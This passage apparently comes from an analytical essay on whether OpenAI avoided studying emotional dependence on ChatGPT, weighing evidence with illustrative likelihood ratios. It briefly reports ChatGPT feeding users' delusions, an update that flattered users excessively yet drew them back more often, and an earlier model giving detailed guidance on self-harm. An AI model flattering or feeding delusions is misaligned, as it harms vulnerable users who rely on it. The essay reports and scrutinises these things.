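A critic could answer that the kind of research changed. The study with MIT examined how using ChatGPT affected people. Most later research measured how well the model responded to people who were already in trouble, which is easier to improve and to report as progress. In a 2026 update, OpenAI gave results for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not for emotional reliance. The company may still be measuring reliance, because it had promised to include it in the standard safety tests for future models. In the document that introduced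 those tests, OpenAI said it built them around cases that its models handled badly.

The years before 2024 look worse for the company. In 2020, OpenAI's technology powered the companion chatbot Replika, and distressed users were writing online that they needed Replika to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its model answered questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Staff argued about whether to let Replika use the model, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Yet OpenAI didn't study attachment to ChatGPT until almost two years after launching it. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm had been foreseen.

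Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the March 2025 emails had alerted the company to behavior it hadn't seen before. He and Krueger could both be right, since ChatGPT's tendency to feed delusions may have been new even though the danger of people depending on a chatbot wasn't. Drift explains the delay better than avoidance does, because there is no sign that OpenAI turned down a proposal to study ChatGPT users before 2024.

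Staff departures add little evidence of strategic avoidance. Krueger left in the spring of 2024, and Andrea Vallone, who helped shape how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis, planned to leave at the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) reports Chloé Bakalar's exit as one of several in the summer of 2026. These losses may have made research harder, but people leave companies for many reasons. A departure would be much stronger evidence if the person said they left because the company had blocked a study of dependence.

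### What did staff know privately?

The most important private results known to outsiders came from the MIT project, and OpenAI published them. One finding was that OpenAI's heaviest users fared worst, which a lawyer could use against the company. Insiders have accused OpenAI of stopping particular economics studies, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report a similar accusation about dependence.

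OpenAI was slower to act on the findings. The researchers suggested encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI took up the suggestion only months later, after reports of severe harm. The criticism had some merit because few heavy users took part in the experiment. But a reminder to take a break is easy to add, and those doubts were a reason to run a larger study.

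OpenAI also has results from product trials that bear on dependence, though the trials were not studies of it. In its trial of the flattering update, people came back more often to a version that its own staff thought too eager to please. The public learned of that comparison from employees, although OpenAI published its own account of the failure soon after withdrawing the update and named emotional over-reliance among the risks. Product teams run such trials all the time, so a company can learn a great deal about what keeps people talking without commissioning research on it.

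Until 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, from late 2026, describes a tiny group that had to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and couldn't keep up with the disturbing ones.

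The people who read alarming conversations at OpenAI know that some users are in serious trouble, so the company would find it hard to argue that nobody there was aware. But the group can't keep up with those conversations, let alone study them, so it has no reliable count of dependent users to withhold. Neglect explains the group's small size at least as well as a wish not to know does. Whether its members asked for a proper study, and how executives answered, would matter more.

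OpenAI describes its monitoring more favorably in its public statements. In August 2025 it said that a small trained team reviews the conversations of users who plan to harm others. It later said that ChatGPT directs people in distress to crisis services and to people they trust. Neither statement addresses the complaint that it has too few staff. Staff numbers may matter less now, since OpenAI reported in 2026 that AI can review millions of conversations and explain how a response affected the user. That also makes it harder for the company to claim in future that it didn't know how ChatGPT affects users.

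### Combining the results

The ratios in the table are illustrative judgments of how strongly each result favors avoidance over specialization, or the reverse. They don't account for other explanations.

| Test | Main result | What it favors | Illustrative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Findings could reduce use and help people suing | Avoidance over specialization; also fits drift | Weak, 1.5 to 1 |
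| Data | OpenAI released totals and tools, but no records that follow users over time | Avoidance over specialization; also fits drift | Moderate, 2 to 1 |
| Funding | It worked with MIT and gave small grants | Specialization over avoidance | Weak, 1.5 to 1 |
| Timing | Research began before the lawsuits and continued after them | Specialization over avoidance; the earlier delay fits drift | Moderate, 2 to 1 |
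| Private research | It published the finding about heavy users | Specialization over avoidance | Fairly strong, 3 to 1 |

We can combine independent results by multiplying their likelihood ratios. In a simpler, invented case, four tests each favor avoidance by 2 to 1, so together they favor it by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1. Someone who initially thought avoidance and specialization equally likely should now put the probability of avoidance at 94%.

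Now suppose two of the four results are decisions by the same cautious legal department, so together they should count only once. The combined ratio is then 8 to 1, and the probability is 89%. If the two results overlap only in part, and the second would still favor avoidance by 1.5 to 1 after we knew about the first, the combined ratio would be 12 to 1.

Overlap matters more in OpenAI's case. In the table, the ratios for the interest and data tests multiply to 3 to 1 in favor of avoidance, and the ratios for the other three tests multiply to 9 to 1 against it. Together, the five ratios give 3 to 1 against avoidance, which would lower its probability from 50% to 25%.

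But the funding, timing and private-research results all depend largely on one decision, to carry out the study with MIT and publish it. If we count only the strongest of the three, the evidence against avoidance shrinks to 3 to 1, which cancels the evidence for it and returns the probability to 50%. That is probably too harsh on OpenAI, because the company later made the grants and published the crisis estimates. However, both came within four months of the Raine lawsuit and may reflect a single effort to answer public criticism, so they shouldn't count as two additional results.

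The record therefore contains about three reasonably independent results. OpenAI's potential losses depend on its business and the courts, not on its research managers' choices. Its failure to offer long-term records is separate from its decision to publish the MIT findings. The lack of records in the grant program is part of that same failure, so it shouldn't count again under funding.

Comparing only avoidance and specialization also leaves out drift. The four invented tests together favor avoidance over specialization by 16 to 1. If drift would have produced the same results just as often as avoidance, someone who began by thinking all three explanations equally likely should then give avoidance and drift about 48% each and specialization 3%. The tests would almost rule out specialization, but they wouldn't show whether the cause was avoidance or drift.

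Drift seems to best explain much of OpenAI's conduct. It fits the long delay before the first study, the attention to how often people returned, and the researchers' uncertainty about how hard to push for break reminders. The MIT project, however, fits specialization. The case for avoidance would be much stronger if it turned out that OpenAI followed heavy users for longer after March 2025, got worse results and kept them private. The California lawsuits may reveal such a study if one exists, and evidence from internal files would depend less on what OpenAI has chosen to publish.
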